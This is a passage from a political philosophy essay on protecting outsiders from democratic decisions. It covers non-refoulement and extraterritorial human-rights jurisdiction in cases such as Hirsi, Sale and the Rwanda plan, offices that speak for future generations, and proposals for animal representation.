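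Song favours treaties in which states limit what they do to one another, though she concedes it is an open question whether they would be fair or enforced. Fan's results suggest when such treaties help. She found little or no cross-border damage between countries that found it reasonably easy to cooperate, and the most damage where cooperation was difficult or the downstream country had little leverage over its neighbour. Joint membership of international organisations was the best predictor of low damage, though countries that get on well may be more likely to join the same organisations. About two thirds of the rivers that cross borders have no cooperative arrangement.

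Even a strong treaty depends on the upstream state continuing to honour it. India and Pakistan kept to the Indus Waters Treaty from 1960 through three wars, and it secures the water supply of 80 per cent of Pakistan's farms. India suspended it in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir killed 26 people. India said two of the three attackers were Pakistani, and Pakistan denied any role. In August 2026 the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague held that the treaty remained fully in force, and India rejected the ruling (*India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says*, The Straits Times, 2026). Pakistan's farmers still have their rivers, but for now this is due as much to engineering limits as to the treaty. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) explains that India is still years away from being able to store or divert water on a large scale.

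Treaties can also leave out people they affect. Egypt and Britain signed an agreement on the Nile in 1929, and Egypt and Sudan divided the water between them in 1959. Ethiopia, where most of that water comes from, was a party to neither. A government may also trade away the interests of some of its own people. The country below the dam could accept cheap electricity for its capital in return for the farmers' water, and the farmers would then depend on their fellow citizens to object.

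People without an effective state cannot use any of these protections. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh have no vote there, and Myanmar, the country they fled, does not recognise them as citizens, so no government has much reason to bargain for them. The United States had a duty to protect the Marshall Islanders during the period when it was testing nuclear bombs in their islands. By 1986 the islanders had their own government, which agreed to settle all claims from the tests in return for a fund of $150 million. A tribunal created under that agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

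## The view that rights should limit what voters may do to outsiders

Some philosophers and many lawyers would deal with most harm to outsiders through rights. They hold that certain rights limit what a vote may do to people outside the electorate, whoever takes part in it, and that courts should be able to enforce those limits. For example, the tribunal that awarded the Marshall Islanders more than $2 billion could decide what American nuclear tests had done to them and their land without settling whether they should have had a vote in American elections.

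### Why the list of voters is not the whole question

Valentini provides much of the philosophical basis for this view by arguing that no general principle can settle who should decide. She thinks theorists go wrong by treating democracy as an ultimate value and then asking which electorate honours it best. She uses "democracy" to mean a family of procedures with votes for everyone, fair elections and more or less majority rule. She argues that values such as equality, stability and respect for basic rights justify those procedures in many settings, but not in a country so divided that elections would bring chaos.

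Other decisions call for other procedures. A donor may choose a charity alone, because the money is theirs. Teachers set their own exams because this tends to produce the fairest ones. A university can sensibly leave an appointment to the whole department, to a small committee or to a committee with outside experts, and the all-affected principle could explain only the first arrangement. Valentini's grievance about the Brexit referendum doesn't fit a principle either. She considers whether years of contributing to British society had earned her a say, but decides that her grievance is explained more by the fact that Britain could easily have included long-term European residents and was changing the terms on which they had moved there.

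In her view, the fact that a decision affects someone usually bears on how it should be made. Whoever makes a decision should consider the interests of the people it affects, within limits that depend on the kind of decision. A hiring panel, for instance, should not choose a candidate for needing the salary most. Beckman, who defends the all-subjected principle, agrees that deciding who belongs to the demos does not settle whose interests its members should consider.

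Rights limit voters more strictly than a duty to consider outsiders does. If a stranger tries to force his way into Valentini's flat, she or the police may use force to keep him out, and it would be absurd to object that he had no part in the decision. The force must meet strict standards, but these do not include giving him a say. She adds that people's rights are to some extent independent of collective decisions, and that a collective decision is valid only if it respects them. In her example the right belongs to the householder, but the same reasoning protects foreigners from a majority, so a vote upstream could not authorise soldiers to shoot the farmers below the dam.

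A right can also protect people better than a ballot, because a small group with votes can still lose every time, as the people of Bikini would have. But people have to agree on what the rights are, and they agree much more readily on a right not to be massacred than on rights over river water.

### The ban on sending people back

Non-refoulement, the legal ban on sending people to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar harm, is the clearest working example of such a right. It protects foreigners from the decisions of a state where they have no vote, often including the people voters most want to remove.

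The best-known limit of this kind is Article 33 of the 1951 Refugee Convention. Under it, a state may not return a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to a territory where their life or freedom would be at risk because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A refugee cannot rely on the article if there are reasonable grounds for regarding them as a danger to the country's security, or if a court has convicted them of a particularly serious crime and they are a danger to the community.

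The 1984 UN Convention against Torture bars states, without exception, from sending anyone, refugee or not, to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that they would be in danger of torture. Its definition of torture is fairly narrow and covers only pain that officials inflict or at least acquiesce in.

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment but doesn't mention deportation. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention in the 46 states of the Council of Europe, extended the ban to removals. Britain wanted to extradite Jens Soering, a young German accused of two murders, to Virginia, where he might have spent years on death row. The court held that sending him there would itself breach Article 3. Britain extradited him only after the Americans confirmed that he would not face a capital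 charge.

In 1996 the court applied the rule to Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom Britain called a threat to national security. It refused to weigh the danger he posed against the danger he faced in India. India had promised that he would not be harmed, but the judges doubted that its government could control the police in Punjab. The two cases suggest that an assurance is worth more when others can check whether it has been kept. Anyone could check whether Virginia had brought a capital charge, but a general promise of good treatment is much harder to check.

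Since then the protection has grown beyond what the refugee treaty offers. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, explains that it now covers general violence in a war, some very serious illnesses and even extreme material poverty. Protection from general violence came first from European Union legislation, and Article 3 now covers it too. The Strasbourg court itself added extreme poverty.

### When a state owes duties abroad

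Human rights treaties raise their own boundary question, because they do not protect everyone in the world against every state. Article 1 of the European Convention requires states to secure its rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", so courts have had to decide when someone outside a state's territory comes within its jurisdiction.

In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a NATO missile hit the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed 16 people. Relatives and a survivor brought the case of Banković against the European members of NATO. The European Court of Human Rights declared it inadmissible in 2001. It held that jurisdiction was essentially territorial and that bombing a city from the air did not amount to governing it. The judges feared that otherwise anyone in the world whom a European state harmed would be within that state's jurisdiction. In effect,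 they rejected an all-affected test for human rights and adopted something close to an all-subjected one.

The court recognises two main exceptions. The first is control of territory. Turkey has kept troops in northern Cyprus since 1974 and is therefore responsible for the whole range of convention rights there, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Extra-territorial jurisdiction of States Parties*. The other is control of a person, as when a state's agents arrest someone abroad.

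*Al-Skeini and Others v The United Kingdom*, decided in 2011, concerned six Iraqis who died in the Basra area in 2003 while Britain was an occupying power. One of them, the hotel receptionist Baha Mousa, died after British soldiers beat him in custody, and Britain conceded that he was within its jurisdiction. The dispute was about the other five, most of whom British soldiers had shot on patrols or raids. The court still called jurisdiction "primarily territorial", but it found that British soldiers had authority and control over the people they killed because Britain had taken over keeping order in Basra. Britain had therefore breached the convention by failing to investigate those five deaths properly. According to the legal scholar Watkins, the test for jurisdiction was once much like the limit that international law places on a state's ordinary lawmaking, but it has shifted to cover anyone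 under the authority and control of the state's agents.

The court's view of where jurisdiction ends has kept changing. In 2021 it refused to find jurisdiction over the active fighting in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. In 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, it found that people whom Russia attacked in Ukraine were within Russian jurisdiction, partly because Russia had planned the attacks over years to gain control of territory. The relatives in Banković might do better today, although a single air strike still looks different from an invasion.

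The test for jurisdiction can decide whether migrants stopped at sea are protected. In May 2009 the Italian navy stopped about 200 people in boats south of Lampedusa, took them on board and handed them to the authorities in Tripoli without examining their claims. Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans sued. In Hirsi Jamaa v Italy (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that they had been under Italy's continuous and exclusive control while on its warships. It found that Italy had breached Article 3 twice, by exposing them to ill-treatment in Libya and to the risk that Libya would send them home.

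The US Supreme Court had decided a very similar case the other way. After a military coup in 1991, tens of thousands of Haitians fled by boat, and in May 1992 President George Bush ordered the Coast Guard to return them without checking whether they were refugees. In the order, quoted in *Non-Refoulement and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, he declared that Article 33 did not cover people outside American territory. President Bill Clinton continued the policy.

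In Sale v Haitian Centers Council (1993) the justices voted eight to one to uphold the US policy of intercepting Haitians at sea and returning them. Justice John Paul Stevens read "return" in Article 33 of the Refugee Convention narrowly, as applying only to people at or inside the border. He also argued that the article's security exception cannot apply on the high seas, because it refers to the country in which the refugee "is". So if the ban on return did apply there, he reasoned, dangerous refugees at sea would have more protection than those in the United States. Stevens acknowledged that the policy might violate the spirit of Article 33. Harry Blackmun, dissenting, wrote that the majority found it legal "because the word 'return' does not mean return".

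The Coast Guard had as much control over the Haitians as the Italian navy had over the Somalis. The results differed because the American justices asked where the treaty applied, while the European judges asked who was in control. The European test fits the purpose of the ban on returning people to danger better, since being returned from a ship is no safer than being returned from a beach. But it also lets governments avoid the duty by not taking control of the people they want to keep out.

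After Hirsi, Italy trained and equipped the Libyan coastguard, which could then bring people back to Libya. In 2017 a Libyan crew, using a vessel that Italy had supplied, intercepted a sinking dinghy, and several people on it drowned. Survivors sued Italy in S.S. and Others v Italy, and in 2025 the Strasbourg court found that Italy had not controlled them or the waters around them. A commentary on the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a growing asymmetry between pushbacks, which European officers carry out, and pullbacks, which others carry out with European help. If a state has duties only to people under its control, a rich state can avoid those duties by paying someone else to exercise that control.

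### Pollution without control

A government can contribute to floods, droughts and heatwaves abroad without controlling anyone there. In Duarte Agostinho, six young people from Portugal tested whether the European Convention on Human Rights covers such harm, suing their own country and 32 other European states over greenhouse gas emissions. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the case in April 2024. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts first, and the other claims failed for lack of jurisdiction. The judges accepted that states control emissions from their own territory and that these emissions harm people elsewhere. But they reasoned that if this created jurisdiction, each state would owe convention duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

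On the same day, the court ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women, who argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. Swiss emissions can also expose a Portuguese pensioner to dangerous heat, but she has no claim against Switzerland in Strasbourg.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had faced the problem in 2021, in the Neubauer case. Young Germans argued that the national climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, and they won. The court reasoned that if Germany used up most of its emissions budget early, the state would later have to restrict people's freedom drastically. Parliament then raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 to 65 per cent below the 1990 level.

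People from Bangladesh and Nepal had joined the case. The judges allowed them to bring their complaint and thought it conceivable that the constitution obliges Germany to protect people abroad, but left the question open. They held that Germany had not broken any such duty, because it had joined the Paris climate agreement and was taking steps to meet it. The argument about future freedom didn't help the foreign complainants, because they will never have to live under German emissions law. Their claim was the weakest even though they faced the gravest floods. They will still benefit a little from the stricter target that the Germans won.

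The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has taken a broader view. In a 2017 advisory opinion, requested by Colombia out of concern about large construction projects in the Caribbean, the court held that people abroad can come within a state's jurisdiction when activities on its territory violate their rights. The state must have effective control over the activity, though not over the people, and there must be a causal link between the activity and the harm. This test would cover the farmers below the dam, whereas the Strasbourg test probably would not. The causal requirement also limits claims much better for a dam than for carbon dioxide, since one can measure how much water a dam holds back.

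In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, gave an opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges held unanimously that every state has a duty under customary law to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if it has not joined the climate treaties. A state that fails in this duty may have to stop the wrongful conduct and compensate an injured state that can show a sufficiently direct link between that conduct and its injury. The court also said that returning people to a place where climate change puts their lives at risk can breach the ban on refoulement.

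Neither opinion binds states the way a judgment does. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so a farmer depends on whether his government chooses to sue.

### The Rwanda plan

In April 2022 the British government agreed with Rwanda to send it some of the people who had crossed the English Channel in small boats to seek asylum. Rwanda would decide their claims, and those who succeeded would live there. In June a judge at the European Court of Human Rights halted the removal of one man on the first flight. Further legal orders followed that evening, and the plane did not leave.

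The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda in November 2023. The judges found a real risk that Rwanda would wrongly reject genuine refugees and return them to danger, though they did not object to sending asylum seekers to a third country as such. Rwanda had rejected every claim from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis in the years for which the court had figures. Under an earlier agreement with Israel, it had secretly moved people on to Uganda despite its promises. Thym points to a further reason, that the Rwandan system did not offer the broad protection from civil war that European law requires.

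The government responded with a treaty and a statute. In the treaty, Rwanda promised not to send anyone to any country except Britain, and agreed to an appeal body that included foreign judges. Parliament passed the Safety of Rwanda Act in April 2024. It required courts to treat Rwanda as a safe country and barred them from considering whether Rwanda might send people on to danger. It also let ministers decide whether to obey emergency orders from the European Court of Human Rights.

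The treaty was a serious reply to the judges because it was meant to change what would happen to people in Rwanda. The Act was a much weaker reply. If the new safeguards worked, the government could have proved it in court. If they didn't, a law calling Rwanda safe would not have helped a Syrian who was being sent back to Syria.

No flight left under the Act. Labour had promised to end the plan and cancelled it within days of winning the July 2024 election. The new Home Secretary said it had cost £700 million and sent four volunteers to Rwanda. Parliament later repealed the Act. So the judges had delayed the plan long enough for voters to end it. The voters could equally have kept it, and the Strasbourg court would then have been the only remaining obstacle.

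### European governments and the case law in 2026

European governments have since tried to narrow the limits together. In May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 Council of Europe states adopted a declaration on migration in Chișinău, Moldova. According to the summary by Kanstinger (2026) in *Committee of Ministers*, they reaffirmed that the ban on torture and inhuman treatment is absolute. But they also wanted the severity threshold for the ban to stay "high and constant", and said that poorer healthcare in the receiving country should prevent removal only in very exceptional cases. They supported "return hubs" in other countries for people who have no right to stay.

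Needleman (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, points out that the declaration has no legal force, although it may carry political weight. Thym finds that it mostly repeats restrictive passages from the court's judgments and does not ask the court to overturn any. The ministers also wrote, in a sentence that could matter more, that the convention is not a means of requiring states "to impose Convention standards on other States". Thym observes that the court did require this when it made removal depend on conditions in the receiving country, and judges who took the sentence literally would have to rethink much of the law since the Soering case.

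He expects the first test to be three cases about people whom Belarus encouraged to cross into the European Union. In one of them, 32 Afghans were stuck in a makeshift camp on the Polish border for more than two months in 2021, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber hearings concerning Latvia, Lithuania and Poland* (2025). The court had heard the cases but not decided them when Thym wrote in June 2026.

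### American removals to third countries

The United States has gone further in practice. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *How the United States Is Using Third Countries to Expand Immigration Control* (2026), it sent more than 25,000 people to at least 30 countries other than their own between January 2025 and mid-October 2026. About 80 per cent went to Mexico and roughly 5,000 went to the other countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *US deported 25,000 to third countries* reports an investigation's finding that the government had set aside $410 million for the receiving countries and for UN agencies that help with the returns.

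The policy is possible because American law lets an immigration judge forbid the government to send someone back to a home country where they would probably face persecution, but does not give that person a right to stay in the United States. Elvis Rodriguez Venturas, whom a court had protected from return to Honduras because of the risk of torture, was sent to Liberia, a country he had never heard of.

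Rahman (2026), in *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations*, describes the procedure for these deportations. If the State Department believes a country's general assurance that it will not persecute or torture the people it receives, officials may remove someone there without further steps. Otherwise, officials tell the person the destination but do not ask whether they are afraid to go. A judge had ordered that Moussa Diawara, a Malian who had lived in the United States for about 25 years, not be returned to Mali. The government sent him to Ghana, and he says officials there put him on a flight to Mali within five days. The Department of Homeland Security says Ghana had given assurances and doubts his fears were genuine.

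A federal appeals court largely ruled against the policy in September 2026, relying on statutes and regulations without deciding the constitutional question. The judges wrote that a right to contest removal "means little" to people who don't learn in advance where they are going. They also doubted that a country could guarantee the safety of every deportee, a concern much like the one the Strasbourg judges had about India in 1996.

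Later that month the Supreme Court let the removals continue while it considers the case. NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court sides with Trump administration in third-country deportations* (2026) reports that this was the third time the court had lifted the same trial judge's restrictions. The justices have not said whether the policy is lawful. They scheduled argument for 9 December 2026 and asked both sides whether lower courts had the power to hear the case. According to Political Wire's *Supreme Court Hears Third-Country Deportation Case* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the government argues that judges have virtually no role in policing these removals. If the court agrees, the ban on refoulement would remain in American law, but many of the people it protects would have no way to invoke it before they are removed.

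### Whether judges should overrule voters

One obvious objection is that a handful of unelected judges should not overrule millions of voters. Waldron, who defends the territorial state, is also a leading critic of judges who strike down legislation. He argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that a vote gives each of them an equal part in settling the question. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges could act democratically if their rulings promoted the equality on which democracy rests. Valentini finds this dispute confusing because one side uses "democracy" to mean the procedure and the other uses it to mean the values behind the procedure. She would ask whether courts protect those values better than the available alternatives.

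Waldron's argument seems weaker when applied to outsiders. A citizen who loses a vote about rights at least took part on equal terms, but the people on the plane to Rwanda had no part in electing the Parliament that declared Rwanda safe. The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely argued in 1980 that judges have the best case for intervening on behalf of people whom the political process shuts out, and he included resident foreigners among them.

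Critics of the courts have a stronger case when judges extend a right well beyond what parliaments agreed to. No government that signed the European Convention in 1950 expected it to cover destitution in another country, and a national parliament cannot amend it alone. Thym sees the 2026 declaration as a legitimate attempt by elected governments to respond to the courts. These objections justify caution about how far the right extends, but they hardly justify letting a majority decide whether torture is likely.

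Judges may also side with their own governments, as eight American justices did in Sale. Courts aren't guaranteed to favour outsiders, who don't appoint judges either.

### Whether states can simply leave

A state may withdraw from the European Convention on six months' notice, and from the Refugee Convention or the Convention against Torture on a year's. Greece's military government left the European Convention in 1969, as it was about to be condemned for torture, and Greece rejoined after the regime fell. Thym sees a real risk that Britain will leave after its next election. Protection for outsiders therefore depends on insiders, who could vote to end it.

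Leaving one treaty may achieve less than supporters of leaving hope. In the Rwanda case, the UK Supreme Court stressed that several other treaties and British statutes also ban refoulement, so a government would have to undo them one by one, in public, and accept the damage to its diplomatic relations each time. A determined government could still do it. The delay mainly helps when a majority is angry for a short time, as the Athenians were about Mytilene.

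Japan left the International Whaling Commission after losing a case over its whaling in the Antarctic, but the whales there are better off than they were before the case. Australia brought the case, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to stop a programme that Japan had described as scientific research. Japan replaced it with a smaller one, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. It now hunts only in its own waters.

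### Outsiders whom this law barely reaches

No one sued on the whales' behalf in that case. Australia relied on a treaty whose stated aims include the orderly development of the whaling industry. International law protects animals mostly as species, as stocks that people want to use, or as things that people care about. The Inter-American judges went a little further in 2017, when they wrote that the right to a healthy environment protects forests, rivers and seas for their own sake. That might help the fish below the dam, but not a chicken in a Swiss shed, whose species is not endangered.

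Such rights also do little for people who need help from abroad. Most enforceable rights forbid a state to do certain things to outsiders, and few require it to keep giving them anything. The main treaty on social and economic rights calls for international assistance, but the United States never ratified it. A patient abroad whose HIV drugs ran out in 2025 could not sue the American government for breaking a promise to treat him.

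People not yet born face an additional difficulty, because a court normally needs a claimant whose rights someone has violated. The German judges in Neubauer held that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people who do not yet exist have no rights of their own to enforce. The young Germans won on the basis of their own futures. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines went further and allowed a group of children to sue against logging licences on behalf of unborn generations as well as themselves. Even there, the unborn were represented only because living children and their parents chose to bring the case.

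## The view that outsiders need representatives, not votes

Some political theorists think speaking for the unborn should be somebody's job, not left to volunteers like the children in the Philippine logging case. They argue that an outsider who cannot vote can still have a representative who has a duty to speak for them and enough standing that governments have to listen.

In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future people. Governments have since set up offices with a similar purpose but weaker powers. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 such offices, past and present. He counted only those with people in post, regular access to government or parliament, and a remit wider than a single policy area.

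### Who can dismiss the representative?

Lagerspetz thinks that having a representative is a way of taking part in a decision only if the people represented can authorise whoever acts for them. A voter can choose her member of parliament, write to complain, and vote for someone else next time. Neither a child who will be born in 2090 nor a salmon can do any of this. So in his view, a spokesperson gives the unborn no share in a decision. He calls speaking for them a surrogate form of representation, to which they have no right.

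Future people can't complain about or sack a guardian who neglects them, as clients can with a lawyer, and other people have to choose the guardian for them. Israel once had a Commissioner for Future Generations, and Rose describes how the post was filled. Candidates needed a relevant degree, five years' experience and two years without political activity. A public committee nominated at least two of them, and the speaker of parliament appointed one with the agreement of a parliamentary committee. That is a sensible way to find an expert, but it let parliament choose the person who would criticise its bills.

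Living foreigners don't have this problem. The farmers below the dam could elect a delegate to the upstream parliament, instruct him and replace him if he represented them badly. The people of Guam, an American territory in the Pacific, already elect a delegate to the House of Representatives who can speak and sit on committees but cannot vote on the final passage of a bill. By Lagerspetz's test, they take part in the House's decisions, though only to a small degree. Defenders of the all-affected principle would ask why adults who are able to vote should settle for a delegate who can't. Representation without a vote is easier to defend for animals and people not yet born, who cannot vote themselves.

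### Future people and the adding up of interests

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö doubts that representing future people makes sense even as a substitute for giving them votes. He distinguishes two reasons for wanting decisions to be democratic. Voting can add up people's interests impartially, in which case each person's influence should match their stake. It can also help find the right answer to a question.

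If democracy adds up interests, everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Our decisions seem to affect future people, who cannot take part, so this principle seems impossible to satisfy. Tännsjö argues that reserving seats for their representatives doesn't help, because future people could never hold those representatives responsible. He also rejects including as many of the affected as possible, since this may bias the result towards those who happen to be available. He instead denies that political decisions affect people several generations away in the ordinary sense, because a different decision would have led to different people being born.

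He then supposes that we appoint representatives anyway. Policy A leads to 10 billion very happy people, and policy B leads to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If the representatives speak for whoever will actually exist, they will approve of whichever policy we choose, since the people it leads to will be glad to be alive. If they speak for everyone who might exist, B wins by 11 billion votes to 10 billion, which seems clearly wrong.

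Weighting the votes by stakes fixes this case. If a very happy life counts for 80 and a barely worthwhile one for 1, policy A wins by 800 billion to 11 billion. But if policy B led to a trillion barely worthwhile lives, it would win by 1,000 billion to 800 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, accepts it, but he knows that most people don't, and he doubts that anyone should design a parliament around it.

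He concludes that in decisions about the distant future, voters should look for the morally right answer instead of adding up interests. He relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right just 16 per cent of the time. Voters may well be wrong more often than right when the right answer would require them to make sacrifices. This suggests that a representative of the future should have the more modest job of improving present voters' judgment, without claiming to cast anyone else's vote.

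Ludvig Beckman has also doubted whether unborn people belong in the demos, and his account of subjection suggests a reason. A law made today claims authority over people born in 2090 only if it is still in force then, and by then they can repeal it. This is a good answer for speed limits and taxes, but a poor one for a species that the dam has wiped out, because no later parliament can bring the species back by repealing the law that authorised the dam. Even if Beckman's account shows that we don't rule future people, we can still leave them with much worse choices.

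### The offices in Wales and Israel

Wales created the best-known of these offices under an Act of 2015. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh parliament, describes how the office works. Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years, after consulting a parliamentary committee. The commissioner advises 55 public bodies, including the government, and can review how they take account of the long term and recommend changes. A public body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation, but the Act lets it refuse for a good reason, and the commissioner cannot block its decisions.

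Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, tested these powers on a proposed £1.3 billion motorway around Newport. She told the public inquiry that the government's preparations risked "permanently damaging the spirit" of the Act, according to Local Transport Today's *M4 relief road 'at odds with the law'* (2017). *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reports the government's reply that her suggestions were "wholly unwarranted". In June 2019 a new First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road because of its cost and the environmental damage it would do. Howe got the result she wanted, but she and the government still disagreed about what the law required. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) describes her arranging a meeting with officials to discuss their "fundamental differences".

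Nobody could ask the people of 2090 whether they wanted the motorway, and some of them might have liked the shorter drive to work. But Howe was applying an Act that present voters' representatives had written, which gave her a firmer basis for her judgement than a guess about what unborn people would want.

The office has a better claim to have influenced a decision in February 2023, when the Welsh government accepted a review panel's recommendations and dropped most of the road schemes the panel had examined. In *Another step in the right direction for future generations*, the commissioner's office says it wrote to the First Minister in October 2022 and that the government's commitments reflected the points it had raised. This is the office's own account, and the government had set up the panel itself, so the government might have made the same decision without the letter.

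The office's budget is also small. At the time of the motorway dispute it had £1.4 million a year, far too little for its remit, according to TransportXtra's *Relief road not the only transport issue*. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as BBC News reported in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. He wrote in Audit Wales' *No time to lose* that many of the barriers he had found five years earlier remained.

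Israel's commissioner had more leverage over legislation. He could examine any bill and appear before the relevant parliamentary committee if he suspected harm to future generations, for example through pollution or damage to pension funds. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice could delay a bill. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, held the post from 2001 to 2006. Some members of parliament resented the interference and the cost, and parliament never appointed a successor and abolished the post in 2010.

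France had a similar experience. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, chairman of its Council for the Rights of Future Generations, resigned in 1995 over the resumption of French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Rose notes that both bodies existed much longer on paper than in practice, because nobody refilled the posts. A government has a reason to leave posts empty in an office that annoys it, and the people the office represents cannot object.

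### Experiments with a spokesperson for the future

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested whether a representative with no formal power can change a decision. They put 180 students in Japan into groups of three and arranged the groups in 12 chains, with each group standing for one generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums, initially 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and to agree how to share the money. If it took the larger sum, both amounts offered to the next group fell by 900 yen. A chain that always took the smaller sum would earn 2,700 yen in every generation, while one that always took the larger would earn nothing in the fifth.

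In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups to come, although that member was paid like everyone else. Of the 35 groups with a spokesperson, 21 (60 per cent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent). The spokespeople also seem to have persuaded others. Of their fellow group members, 54 per cent ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without a spokesperson.

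The result also shows the authorisation problem on a small scale. Ten of the 33 spokespeople whose final opinion was clear favoured the option that cost later groups money, and those groups could not replace them.

Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have been unusually keen to do what their professors seemed to want, and that one person has more influence in a group of three than in a larger one. The next generation was also in the waiting room, which makes it easier to care about than people a century away. Later groups could see what earlier ones had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent of each other.

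Later studies found smaller effects. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran the game with 504 adults in Bangladesh. In Dhaka, 13 of 42 groups with a spokesperson for the future chose sustainably, against 12 of 42 without one. In farming villages, 36 of 42 groups with a spokesperson did so, against 31 of 42 without. The overall effect was not statistically significant. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, describe the village effect as significant, but a gap of five groups could easily arise by chance. The difference between villagers and city dwellers was much larger, with villagers choosing sustainably far more often whether or not their group had a spokesperson.

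In Kuo and colleagues' own survey experiment with 950 people in Taiwan, those who first imagined life in a future generation were 11 per cent more likely to choose a carbon tax. In another experiment they review, the same kind of exercise had no effect on donations to environmental groups. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a version of the game with single players, who first took the next generation's place and said what they wanted from the present one. That made them 15.8 per cent more likely to choose sustainably. Nobody acted as a representative in the Taiwan survey or the single-player game. The effect in Japan may therefore have come partly from thinking about the future at all, which a government could encourage without creating an office.

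Extra votes increased sustainable choices less than a spokesperson did. In *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020), 144 Japanese students played the same game but voted privately instead of talking. Groups chose the sustainable option about 9 per cent of the time under ordinary voting. This rose to 15 per cent when one member had an extra vote to cast for later groups, and to 17 per cent when all three had one. In an earlier experiment with a simpler game, proxy votes didn't help. People did not always cast the extra vote for the future, and when one member had an extra vote, some of the others switched to the selfish option. These results give some support for preferring spokespeople to extra votes, although removing the discussion had already made players much more selfish.

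A spokesperson's influence may also stop at the border. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, a study of 1,781 people using the same game, found that players in Japan and China chose less sustainably when the benefits would go to future people of the other country. The Welsh commissioner's duty is to future generations in Wales, and a similar office upstream of the dam would have no duty to the people who will live below it.

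### Votes cast for animals

Goodin extended the argument to nature in a 1996 article, *Enfranchising the Earth, and its Alternatives*. He reasoned that if animals and other parts of nature have interests, their inability to vote is a practical obstacle and doesn't justify ignoring them. He suggested that people could act as trustees for nature, much as parents do for their children. He considered this second best, and mainly hoped that enough voters would come to treat nature's interests as their own.

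The philosopher Ioan-Radu Motoarcă argues that animals should have actual votes, cast by human representatives. *Should animals have voting rights?* (2024), the publisher's summary of his paper in the journal Analysis, says the representatives would vote on matters such as farming standards, fishing rules and pet care, but not on abortion or prostitution. On questions like environmental policy, where the effects on animals may be hard to judge, they could abstain until scientists agreed or vote as they thought best. Motoarcă answers the objection that animals aren't competent to vote by saying that it is hard to find a test of competence everyone would accept. Children and some people with mental disabilities would fail many such tests, and other people already act for them in court.

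In a post on OUPblog, he explains why he doesn't ask only for better animal welfare laws. Existing laws have a dismal record, with billions of animals slaughtered every year. A vote could also apply to policies that nobody could list in a law in advance, such as subsidies for sheds. And he thinks it is easier to ask the public to give animals a voice than to ban all harm to them.

Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), in *Representing Animals*, think this kind of representation would leave animals worse off. We let parents decide for a child because they know the child well and we trust them to want what is best for it. A committee appointed by political parties has no such bond with a pig. Several groups would claim to be the animals' true friends, as bullfighters in Portugal already do when they say the bull enjoys the fight. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan compare the arrangement to a committee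 of men voting on behalf of women.

Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan also pose a dilemma. If animals' interests are simple, such as food and freedom from pain, as Motoarcă says, nobody needs to deliberate about them, and a vote can only put them at risk. If those interests are complicated, the representatives cannot be trusted to know them. Either way, Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan would prefer constitutional rights, because a right not to suffer cruelty, like a human right to life, shouldn't depend on who wins a vote.

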